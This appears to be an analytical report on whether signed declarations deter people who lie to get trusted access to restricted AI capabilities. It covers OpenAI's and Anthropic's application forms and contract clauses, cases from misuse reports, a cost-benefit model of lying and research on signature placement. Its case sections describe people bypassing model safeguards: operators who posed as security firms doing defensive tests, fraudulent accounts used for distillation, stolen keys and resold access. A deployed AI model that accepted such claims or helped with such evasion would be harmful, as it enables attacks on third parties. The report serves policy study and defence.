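# Self-attestation and vetting for access to dangerous AI capabilities: does signing a declaration deter applicants who lie?

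## What applicants sign when they ask for restricted AI capabilities

The largest AI companies restrict some of their models' abilities. For hacking and parts of biology, they run trusted-access programmes, which lift some restrictions for approved applicants. An applicant fills in a form about itself and its plans, then signs a statement that the answers are true. This statement, made without proof, is called a self-attestation or declaration. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such programmes but ask for rather different promises. Whether signing has any effect on an applicant who is willing to lie depends partly on what those promises are.

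### Why companies restrict these abilities and then reopen them

These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful work. To learn how serious a flaw in its software is, a security team will often write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. An intruder needs the same code. A company that sees only the request cannot easily tell the two apart, so it tends to block both. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its filters for security-related requests also stop legitimate defensive work. Anthropic also blocks some dual-use work by default and lets defenders apply for an adjustment, according to *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that by August 2026 many defenders were running into high refusal rates across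 the leading models.

One of OpenAI's own tests gives an idea of how much approval can change. The company put requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login, to several models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The lower tier of approval takes away the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals in place, and it moved the figure only to 2.0%. On that test, nearly everything a dishonest applicant might want sat behind the higher tier. (The lower tier still opens useful things that the test left out, malware analysis among them.)

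Both companies say they are restoring access to these capabilities because they expect attackers to get comparable tools soon and want defenders to have them first. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest users are those with direct access to the model, because they can try to steer it toward harm. Users who receive only a finished patch or a security alert are much less risky. A company can therefore serve many defenders by selling them patches without giving them access to the model. It has far less need to trust what those customers say, so declarations matter most for people who want to write their own prompts.

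The reasoning for biology is similar. In its form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI lists drug development, diagnostics and preparation for epidemics as the benefits and harmful biological activity as the risk. OpenAI says the extra information helps it tell credible users from those without a scientific need.

### The programmes in December 2026

Programme names and access levels have changed, which makes older descriptions confusing. In June 2026, OpenAI called its cyber access programme Trusted Access for Cyber. Its help article of that name described the programme as the "governance model" for Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. By November, OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for the access programme too. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

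| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, for penetration testing and exploit development |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models, for biology work |
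| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind (Discovery and Research tiers) | Organisations, including labs at US universities | Models built for life sciences |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

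Daybreak Blue no longer loosens safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the organisation has Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval on top of Red. GPT-Rosalind's Discovery tier covers everyday scientific work under stricter monitoring, while OpenAI reserves the Research tier for frontier biology, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approval at any tier changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology filters as everyone else.

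### One application, step by step

In August 2026, OpenAI's intake form for companies seeking its cyber models first asked the applicant to identify the organisation and name a contact person, who was also the person submitting the form. The applicant then described its relationship to OpenAI and how it intended to use the programme. Next came the legal terms and four statements by the signer, followed by the submit button. The signer went through an identity check only after submitting the form, providing a government ID and some basic facts about the business.

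If OpenAI requests it, Persona, an outside firm that checks identities, emails the contact person to verify the business. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI then runs its own checks of eligibility and suitability and tells the organisation which tier it has. Access begins only when an administrator switches it on for particular users or projects.

When the declaration comes before the identity check, an impostor can sign it and then quit at the check, leaving a signature that binds nobody. Anthropic's portal verifies applicants first, then has them choose a tier, submit evidence and finally accept the terms. That order seems better because the applicant has been identified by the time they accept anything.

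Reviewers at both companies then weigh the answers against whatever else they can find. Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is verification in the strict sense, because the applicant does not control the evidence. Higher tiers take more effort to review. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks (longer at present, because of demand), and it sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants it turns down can try again after seven days. OpenAI warns individual applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The lack of explanation is frustrating for honest researchers, but it also gives dishonest ones less to learn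 from.

Approved applicants can also lose access. An individual on Daybreak Blue who switches off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI has also removed some Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process and told their owners to reapply. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

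### The clauses

The wording of these forms goes out of date quickly. The OpenAI cyber terms discussed here date from 9 August 2026 and the biology terms from 1 September. OpenAI has since retitled the cyber form *Request Daybreak Access*. The biology terms let OpenAI change the conditions by posting a new version, which a customer accepts by continuing to use the programme. Anyone running such a scheme should therefore keep a copy of the exact text each applicant signed.

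The central promise is the same in both sets of terms. The customer "represents and warrants" that the information on the form is "true and correct in all respects". A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, and the other side has remedies if it is false. This warranty makes no exception for facts the customer did not know or for details that don't matter, so an honest mistake in an address breaches it just as an invented employer does.

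The person who signs makes a softer statement, declaring that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence". This wording allows for honest mistakes, but the signer is also claiming to have made inquiries. Someone who filled in the form from memory and asked no colleague has therefore signed something false, even if every answer is right. The signer also confirms that they have authority to sign for the organisation and have obtained its internal approvals.

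The duty to report changes is drafted less carefully. The customer promises to tell OpenAI of "any material changes" to its answers. But the next sentence makes failing to report a change in any of the information a material breach, which in contract law usually means one serious enough to let the other side end the agreement. Read literally, a customer that doesn't report a new phone number for its contact person has committed a material breach, although it promised to report only material changes. A single standard would be better. The same sentence makes false or misleading answers a material breach, so the customer has agreed in advance, at least on paper, that any lie on the form is serious.

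The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what it has to pay third parties because someone used the approved credentials in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this are exempt. In the cyber version, but not the biology version, OpenAI adds that the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. The clause covers only misuse that costs OpenAI money, so an applicant who lied to get in and then did nothing harmful would owe nothing under it.

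OpenAI also keeps the right to take any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion, including ending access without a refund. It can cut someone off without proving that they lied, so it doesn't need the warranty to impose the easiest sanction.

On *Request access*, OpenAI's July 2026 form for GPT-Rosalind, the applicant clicked "I certify" beside the same wording about knowledge and due inquiry, and approved organisations agreed to the service terms separately. Now an authorised member can apply, but a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before OpenAI activates access. An employee who invents a research project would have to get it past the owner or administrator, unless the employee holds that role or the two are working together.

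Anthropic puts its weight elsewhere, on security controls. For Defense Access an organisation must be able to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the authentication has to resist phishing, and long-lived keys are out altogether. Red Team Access already calls for phishing-resistant sign-in, along with:

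- accounts on the company's own domain
- devices the organisation controls
- controls on outbound network traffic
- background checks

Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. An organisation that wants to use Claude on its customers' behalf must file a further application for each service. It gives the name and title of a company officer who signs off. In an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it also confirms six security commitments.

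### Who I am, what I will do, what controls I have

These forms contain three kinds of statements, some of which a company can check much more thoroughly than others on the day of signing.

Statements of identity are the easiest to check. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it asks businesses for a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's checks on individuals also use signals such as device health, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An AI company can complete these checks during the application. It can also check some of an applicant firm's professional standing, for example through a public credit for discovering a vulnerability. However, confirming an applicant's identity provides little evidence of their intentions.

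Statements of purpose describe future acts, which nobody can check on the day of signing. OpenAI's biology programme requires applicants to show a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission, which tests whether the stated purpose is plausible. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic confirms that somebody with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. Anthropic can ask for a redacted report of an earlier test, which shows what the team did then. Only later monitoring of how the customer uses the model can show whether it kept to its stated purpose.

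Anthropic can directly check some of an applicant's statements about its controls, but not others. In the Claude Console, the site where organisations manage their use of Claude, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements for its tier, including the rule on API keys. An attestation about those keys adds almost nothing, because the software already enforces the rule. But Anthropic cannot see from its own systems whether a penetration-testing firm ran background checks on its staff, and would need documents or an audit to find out. An independent security certificate, such as a SOC 2 report, supports an applicant's claims in general but does not confirm every control on the list.

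OpenAI verifies protection against phishing for individuals but lets organisations declare it. Individuals on Daybreak must register a physical security key, which sends signed information about its model for OpenAI to verify. (Engineers also call this hardware check "attestation".) Organisations can instead attest that their single sign-on resists phishing, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*.

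### Attestation, warranty, oath and perjury

People use "attestation", "warranty" and "misrepresentation" loosely, but the differences determine what a false answer counts as. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. It becomes a warranty when it is part of a contract and the signer promises that the fact is true, as in the OpenAI terms. A false statement is a misrepresentation if the other party relied on it in granting something, even if nobody used the word "warrant".

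An oath is a more formal, solemn promise to tell the truth, usually made before someone the law empowers to administer it, such as a judge or a notary. (The honesty oaths that psychologists study are looser promises to be truthful, made before the chance to lie arises.) Perjury is the crime of knowingly stating a material falsehood under oath, or in a writing that the law treats as sworn. A falsehood is "material" in this sense, which differs from the one in "material breach", if it was capable of influencing the decision it was made to obtain.

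Lying on a company's form is not by itself perjury. Nobody administers an oath, and the OpenAI statements use the words "declare", "confirm" and "certify" without mentioning a penalty for perjury. Adding such a phrase to a private form would not obviously help, because the law, not the company's wording, determines which writings count as sworn. A lie on the form may still be a breach of contract or, depending on the facts, fraud.

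### What the signature is for

The form could collect the same information without a signature, but a signature may deter lying and give the company grounds for action afterwards. Some people who would have lied on an unsigned form might tell the truth or not apply, because they expect consequences or dislike putting their name to a lie. If someone lies anyway, the company would have a specific false statement, with a name and a date, to take to a court or a prosecutor.

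A declaration that deters nobody may still be useful in a lawsuit, and one with no legal force might still put some people off. Deterrence and legal use also call for different wording. To deter, a declaration should be short and concrete enough that applicants take it in while filling out the form, whereas one meant to support a legal claim should be precise and complete, even if applicants skim it. The phrase "true and correct in all respects", in the middle of an addendum, seems written for a later dispute. The declaration's legal value also depends on the identity check, since a warranty signed with stolen documents gives the company a claim against the wrong person.

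OpenAI does not present the signature as enough on its own. It lists "legal attestations" as one of five ways it controls access to Daybreak, along with identity verification, account security, monitoring and restrictions on use. On the application form, OpenAI says it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

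## Who deceives AI providers, and what a declaration changes for them

Applicants for restricted capabilities differ in what they want and in what they stand to lose by lying. They fall into five groups: honest applicants, legitimate applicants who overstate their controls or credentials, criminals, state-backed groups, and people using someone else's account. The groups overlap. A criminal may use a stolen account, and a state may employ a scientist who doesn't know what the work is for.

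Most of the public evidence about the dishonest groups comes from AI companies' reports on misuse. The fullest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Nearly all of them involve ordinary accounts, whose holders never signed the kind of declaration that trusted-access programmes use. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about who deceives AI companies but very little about how often applicants lie on a form.

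### Honest applicants and legitimate ones who exaggerate

Honest applicants mostly apply because the ordinary safeguards interfere with their work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, says that even work unrelated to security may occasionally trigger the company's filters, and that the company wants very few users to need trusted access.

An honest applicant can also lose access, and reapplying may not restore it. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user who had lost Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault at the company wrote that the new identity check then rated them ineligible, after more than a month of approved access. Another user described the same problem in August. These are the users' own accounts, but anyone who counted rejections and withdrawals of access to estimate how many applicants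 lie would include people like them.

Legitimate applicants who exaggerate are harder to find in the record. A small penetration-testing firm might run background checks on its permanent staff but not its freelancers, and still confirm on the form that it checks everyone. A consultant might list a lapsed certificate. Both would do the work they describe and would probably harm nobody with the access. No AI company has published a case of this kind. The group could still be large, because investigators usually start from harmful use and work back to the account, but it could also be tiny.

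Their exaggerations still matter, because the controls they describe keep other people out. Anthropic reports that the stolen access sold to criminals comes most often from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed their keys. A firm that overstates how well it protects its keys may never misuse the model itself, but those keys may still give access to someone who does.

### Criminals

In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that people used for cybercrime while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). They were trying to fool the targets of their scams, not OpenAI. Still, someone who impersonates a law firm for a living is unlikely to hesitate to sign a false declaration.

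Some criminals could apply with a real name and real achievements, and lie only about what they meant to do next. The groups that Anthropic disrupted included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, it is a problem for reviewers, who treat a public record of finding flaws as a sign of good standing.

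Criminals also specifically want restricted models. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. It had hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from data it stole earlier, which gives some idea of the sums that might make access worth lying for.

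Anthropic also writes that some groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. This seems to be the only published statement by a provider that names such programmes as a target. Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe anybody filing a false application. The examples that follow are about stolen credentials.

### State-backed groups

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude in September 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out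 defensive tests.

That is very close to what trusted-access programmes ask testers to state. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, for example, requires that a request concern systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authority to test. But the operators in 2025 made their claim in conversation with a model, where nobody reviewed it and they signed nothing. The case is evidence that such a group will tell this lie when it risks nothing by lying. They would probably also have told it on a signed form after an identity check, since people working for a government abroad have little to fear from a breach-of-contract claim by an American company, but that is a guess.

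Other cases involved false affiliations. A user in China posed as a US defence manufacturer while using Claude to work on an anti-torpedo system, including a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy, though it could not tie the account to a particular organisation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts originating in Russia that promoted an institute describing itself as an "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

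Reviewers may struggle to tell state-backed groups from criminals or students. Anthropic no longer regards an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI does much of the skilled work. It identified two members of one espionage operation as undergraduates at a Chinese university, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Either could have truthfully given their name and university on an application form.

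### People using someone else's account

The largest publicly reported numbers involve accounts whose nominal holder is not the real user. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. It said they had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, who it said had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI announced in a post listed on its *Security* page that it too had disrupted a distillation campaign.

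The number of people who decided to deceive Anthropic was smaller than the 49,000 accounts suggest. It may have been a few hundred or fewer, but nobody has published it. According to Anthropic, a single network managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

In its February post, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations because fraudsters exploited these routes most often to set up accounts. In all three, a customer gains something by claiming a certain status. That fits the idea that people lie where a claim earns a reward, although Anthropic did not say how many accounts came through each route or what their holders had claimed.

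Resale is an everyday form of deceiving AI providers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI permits use of its models in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building spend their days selling access to these models. The resellers forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. Uren lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the buyers, who may pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Most of them presumably want help with ordinary work.

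If anyone signed a declaration for a purchased account, it was the person who registered it. The buyer never sees the text, so improving its wording could not affect them.

Declarations also don't identify people who use stolen accounts. Thieves who take a customer's credentials gain something to sell, computing power at the customer's expense, and what Anthropic calls "cover", because their activity appears under the owner's name. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Everything the real owners of those keys had declared about themselves may have been true, and an investigator who pulled the signed form for one of these accounts would find the victim's name.

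### Five biology cases with no clear answer

The five cases of biological research in Anthropic's September report also fit the five groups badly. In the first, Claude's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judges that Claude gave mostly clerical help there.

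The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A customer of a resale service had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters let it through because the proposed research aimed to weaken a virus by deleting one of its genes. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

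Anthropic banned the accounts. All five cases involved somebody evading its regional restrictions, so the users certainly deceived it about where or who they were. It is unclear whether they also lied about their purpose. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes that remark, along with Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release. Weber called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't establish that. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use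 AI for biological weapons* also suggests more certainty than the article, which notes that Anthropic alleges no intent to harm.

Anthropic searched thirty days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. So even among these users, someone who lied about their location would usually have been hiding harmless work, and a programme that treated every such lie as a sign of a weapons project would mostly be wrong.

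Anthropic also cites a historical case, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's real aim. If a supplier had asked these scientists to declare that their purposes were peaceful, they could have signed in good faith. A declaration can't deter such people, because they aren't lying. It might help to have someone more senior in the institution sign as well, although at Biopreparat that person would have known the real aim and had reason to hide it.

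Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate helpful from harmful biology at this level, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This makes vetting more important, including the statements applicants make about themselves.

### No published count of false declarations

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants to its trusted-access programmes made false statements, how many applications it checked closely, or how many approvals it withdrew because an answer turned out to be untrue. The base rate of each dishonest group discussed here, meaning its share of all applicants, is therefore unknown.

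Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, its strongest models at the time, and that case was distillation. Anthropic also says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Vetting may explain this, but Mythos may also have had few users, or dishonest users may have behaved well enough to avoid notice. Fable was open to the public, so the near absence of misuse there points to the model's filters more than to the vetting of customers.

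### When a lie is worth telling

Without a count of applicants who lie, a designer has to reason about who would. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) models an offence as a decision under risk, in which a person weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If people weighed nothing else, anyone sure of not being caught would lie to gain a single dollar.

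Many people are reluctant to lie even when they face no penalty, because lying makes them uncomfortable or lowers their self-respect. This is called a lying cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who wants to make a good impression but whose lying cost grows as the message moves further from the truth. In the model, senders exaggerate, and receivers expect this and discount what they hear. Something similar could happen with access forms. If reviewers assume that every firm exaggerates its controls, a strictly honest firm looks worse than it is and has a reason to start exaggerating too.

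*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, presents evidence that people are reluctant to lie even when lying would earn them money. It pools 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a volunteer rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher report. The experimenter can't know whether a given person lied, but can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. Participants couldn't be caught or punished, yet on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference.

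The largest stakes were only around $50, though, far less than access to a hacking model could be worth, and the volunteers were not professional criminals. Abeler and colleagues concluded from further experiments that people care about both being honest and appearing honest. A signature might affect the second concern, since it attaches the applicant's name to the lie.

Together, these ideas give a rule. A person lies when

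V > c + p × F

where V is the value of access, c is the lying cost, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. The penalty includes everything bad that follows from being caught, such as lost clients and legal trouble as well as any payment. A declaration can raise c, by making the lie more uncomfortable, and F, by adding legal consequences.

### A consultant and a criminal

This example uses two applicants and invented dollar figures. The first is a consultant who would use the model for legitimate testing but has to claim falsely that everyone on the team has passed a background check. Access is worth $2,000 to the consultant. The second is a criminal abroad who wants to break into companies and values access at $50,000. In this example, signing a declaration adds $300 to the consultant's lying cost and $10,000 to the penalty for either applicant.

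| | Consultant | Criminal abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of being caught | 5% | 1% |
| Lying cost, without and with the declaration | 500, then 800 | 0, then 0 |
| Penalty, without and with the declaration | 20,000, then 30,000 | 20,000, then 30,000 |
| Total expected cost of lying | 1,500, then 2,300 | 200, then 300 |
| Decision | Lies, then tells the truth | Lies both times |

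Without the declaration, the consultant's expected cost of lying is 500 plus 5% of 20,000, or 1,500. That is less than the 2,000 gain, so the consultant lies. With the declaration, the cost is 800 plus 5% of 30,000, or 2,300, so lying would lose money. The declaration also raises the criminal's expected cost, but only from 200 to 300, far less than the prize of 50,000.

If the figures are roughly right, a declaration works on the applicants who worry an AI company least. It still has some value, because a firm that admits its controls are weak, and then fixes them or goes without access, closes one of the routes that criminals use, as the stolen keys show.

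### What the result depends on

The consultant stops lying only if the declaration raises both the lying cost and the penalty. The extra lying cost alone brings the total to 1,800, and the consultant still lies. The extra penalty alone brings it to exactly 2,000, which leaves the consultant indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Neither increase comes from data, and experiments on oaths suggest that the extra lying cost depends heavily on the wording.

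The penalty is even more doubtful. The indemnity in OpenAI's cyber terms would cost this consultant nothing, because it covers only misuse. The extra 10,000 would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from losing clients who hear about the false statement, or from a fraud case. If the declaration adds only 2,000 to the penalty, the total is 1,900 and the consultant still lies.

The chance of being caught does a lot of the work too. With the other figures fixed, the declaration changes the consultant's decision only if that chance lies between 4% and 7.5%. Below 4% the consultant lies with or without it, and above 7.5% the consultant is truthful anyway. Doubling the chance from 5% to 10%, with no declaration at all, would raise the expected cost to 2,500, which is more than the declaration achieves. What counts here is the chance that the applicant believes in, which may be far from the real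 one. A company that checks thoroughly and tells nobody gets little deterrence for its trouble. (How people respond to warnings about checks and penalties is an empirical question with its own literature.)

The value of access means the gain from lying over the best honest alternative. If the consultant could truthfully qualify for a lower tier worth 700, lying would gain only 1,300, which is less than the original cost of 1,500, and no declaration would be needed. Giving applicants an honest route to something useful may reduce lying as effectively as any threat.

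When another company offers a comparable model, access to any one company's model is also less valuable, so applicants have less incentive to lie to get it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it judged less protected. The harm may still happen, but with another company's model.

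The result for the criminal depends on assuming no conscience and a small expected penalty. With a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 5 million to make the criminal tell the truth. Raising the chance of being caught doesn't help much on its own, because even a certain penalty of 30,000 is smaller than the prize. A check that catches the lie before access begins can stop the criminal, and it also lowers the expected gain from lying. If the check rejects 30% of false applications, the consultant's expected gain drops from 2,000 to 1,400, below the original cost of 1,500. The criminal's drops to 35,000, so the criminal still applies but now fails 30% of the time.

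The rule leaves out honest applicants. Suppose an honest researcher sees a 1% chance that the company will mistake an innocent error for a lie. At these penalties, the declaration raises the researcher's expected cost of applying from 200 to 300, as it does for the criminal. A security team that would use the model every day would still apply, but someone who would use it twice a year and values it at 250 would not. A harsh declaration can therefore drive away honest applicants while the criminals stay, and the company would see only that applications had fallen.

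### Wrongdoers who fear a signed record

One reply is that some wrongdoers fear leaving a signed record, even if they have no qualms about lying. Proving that a signed statement was false may be much easier than proving what somebody intended. In the model, the signature therefore raises both the chance of being caught and the penalty, at least for people whom a court can reach.

A declaration seems most likely to deter an insider, such as an employee of a real security firm who lives in the same country as the AI company and plans to sell exploits on the side. Suppose access is worth 50,000 to this person, while a conviction would mean prison and the end of a career, a loss they might value at 1,500,000. At a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 15,000, so lying is worthwhile. If the signed record raises the chance to 5%, the expected penalty is 75,000 and lying is not worthwhile.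 The consequences depend on which laws apply to a false statement on a private company's form and whether a prosecutor pursues the case.

Anthropic's cases offer some evidence that people who deceive AI providers fear consequences. Many of the actors went to considerable trouble to hide their real names and locations from Anthropic, which they probably wouldn't have done if they feared no consequences at all. But some of this concealment was necessary just to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

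Their behaviour also suggests that people respond to that fear by hiding who they are rather than by stopping. They used invented identities or somebody else's account. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya work, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using accounts registered to new identities. A record signed in an invented name frightens nobody, so the fear of leaving a record can deter only people who have to apply as themselves. How many people that covers depends on the identity check that comes before the signature.

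## Where the signature goes: the finding that did not hold up

Anyone drafting a declaration has to decide whether applicants sign it before or after they answer the questions. On OpenAI's cyber form of August 2026, the signer's four statements came last. For most of the 2010s, a behavioural scientist would probably have called that a mistake. A well-known 2012 paper had reported that people lie much less when they sign at the top, and governments around the world tried the idea on their own forms. The same researchers later failed to reproduce the result, and others showed that someone had fabricated some of the paper's data.

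### Why the order might matter

In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued that writing one's own name draws attention to oneself. People who are thinking about themselves tend to compare what they are about to do with their own standards, so signing just before a chance to lie should make lying feel worse, and some of them will tell the truth.

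On this account, a signature at the end comes too late, because someone who has just lied has already excused it (perhaps by thinking that everybody rounds up a little), and signing doesn't make them reconsider. Shu and colleagues noted that witnesses promise to tell the truth before they testify.

If the theory were right, moving the signature would be an easy improvement. It might sway someone like the consultant who exaggerates the firm's background checks, but not a criminal who has no qualms about lying.

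### The 2012 experiments

In the first of two laboratory studies, 101 students and university employees had five minutes to work on 20 number puzzles, earning $1 for each one they solved. In another room, they then filled in a form modelled on a US tax return, where they reported how many puzzles they had solved, paid a 20% "tax" on their earnings, and claimed back the time and cost of travelling to the laboratory. One group signed at the top, one signed at the bottom, and one didn't sign at all. Signers declared that the return was correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, a statement close to the one OpenAI's signers now accept.

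Participants believed that they could inflate their reports safely. But a digit hidden in the form's code number let the researchers match each form to a worksheet and see who had lied. These are the results that Shu and colleagues published:

| | Signed at the top | Signed at the bottom | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who overstated their puzzles | 37% | 79% | 64% |
| Average number of puzzles overstated | 0.77 | 3.94 | 2.52 |
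| Average travel expenses claimed | $5.27 | $9.62 | $8.45 |

On these figures, people who signed at the bottom were no more honest than people who did not sign, so the usual kind of declaration would do nothing to encourage honesty.

The other laboratory study was meant to show why. Sixty people did a similar task with higher pay and a higher tax, and 37% of those who signed at the top cheated, compared with 63% of those who signed at the bottom. Afterwards they completed word fragments, some of which could become either an ethical word or a neutral one, such as "moral" or "rural" for a fragment ending in RAL. People who had signed first averaged 1.40 ethical words out of a possible three, and the others averaged 0.87. Shu and colleagues took this as evidence that signing first had made people think about ethics.

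The third study made the idea attractive to companies. A car insurer in the southeastern United States asked customers to report the odometer reading of each insured car. Customers had a reason to report low, because fewer miles meant a lower premium. Half of them signed a promise of truthfulness at the end of the form, as usual, and half signed it at the beginning. Across 13,488 forms covering 20,741 cars, the customers who signed first appeared to have driven about 2,428 more miles per car, a difference of roughly 10%. Shu and colleagues estimated that the difference was worth at least $48 a year in premiums for each car.

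### A promise on Guatemala's tax website

Guatemala's tax authority tried a version of the idea on a much larger scale. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017) covers 627,242 taxpayers who filed about 3.2 million returns online between August 2014 and January 2015. Before reaching the tax form, each taxpayer had to pass a CAPTCHA, a pop-up test in which people copy jumbled characters to show they are not a machine. The website picked one of seven versions at random.

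One version was the ordinary test. Another added the declaration "I will fill out this form honestly", and taxpayers had to type their name beneath it to continue. Two of the other five showed taxpayers what taxes pay for, or how many people had faced legal proceedings over their taxes. The remaining three made them choose which public services should get their money, how the state should punish cheats, or whether they thought of themselves as an honest taxpayer or a busy one. None of the six changes affected the average amount of tax that people declared.

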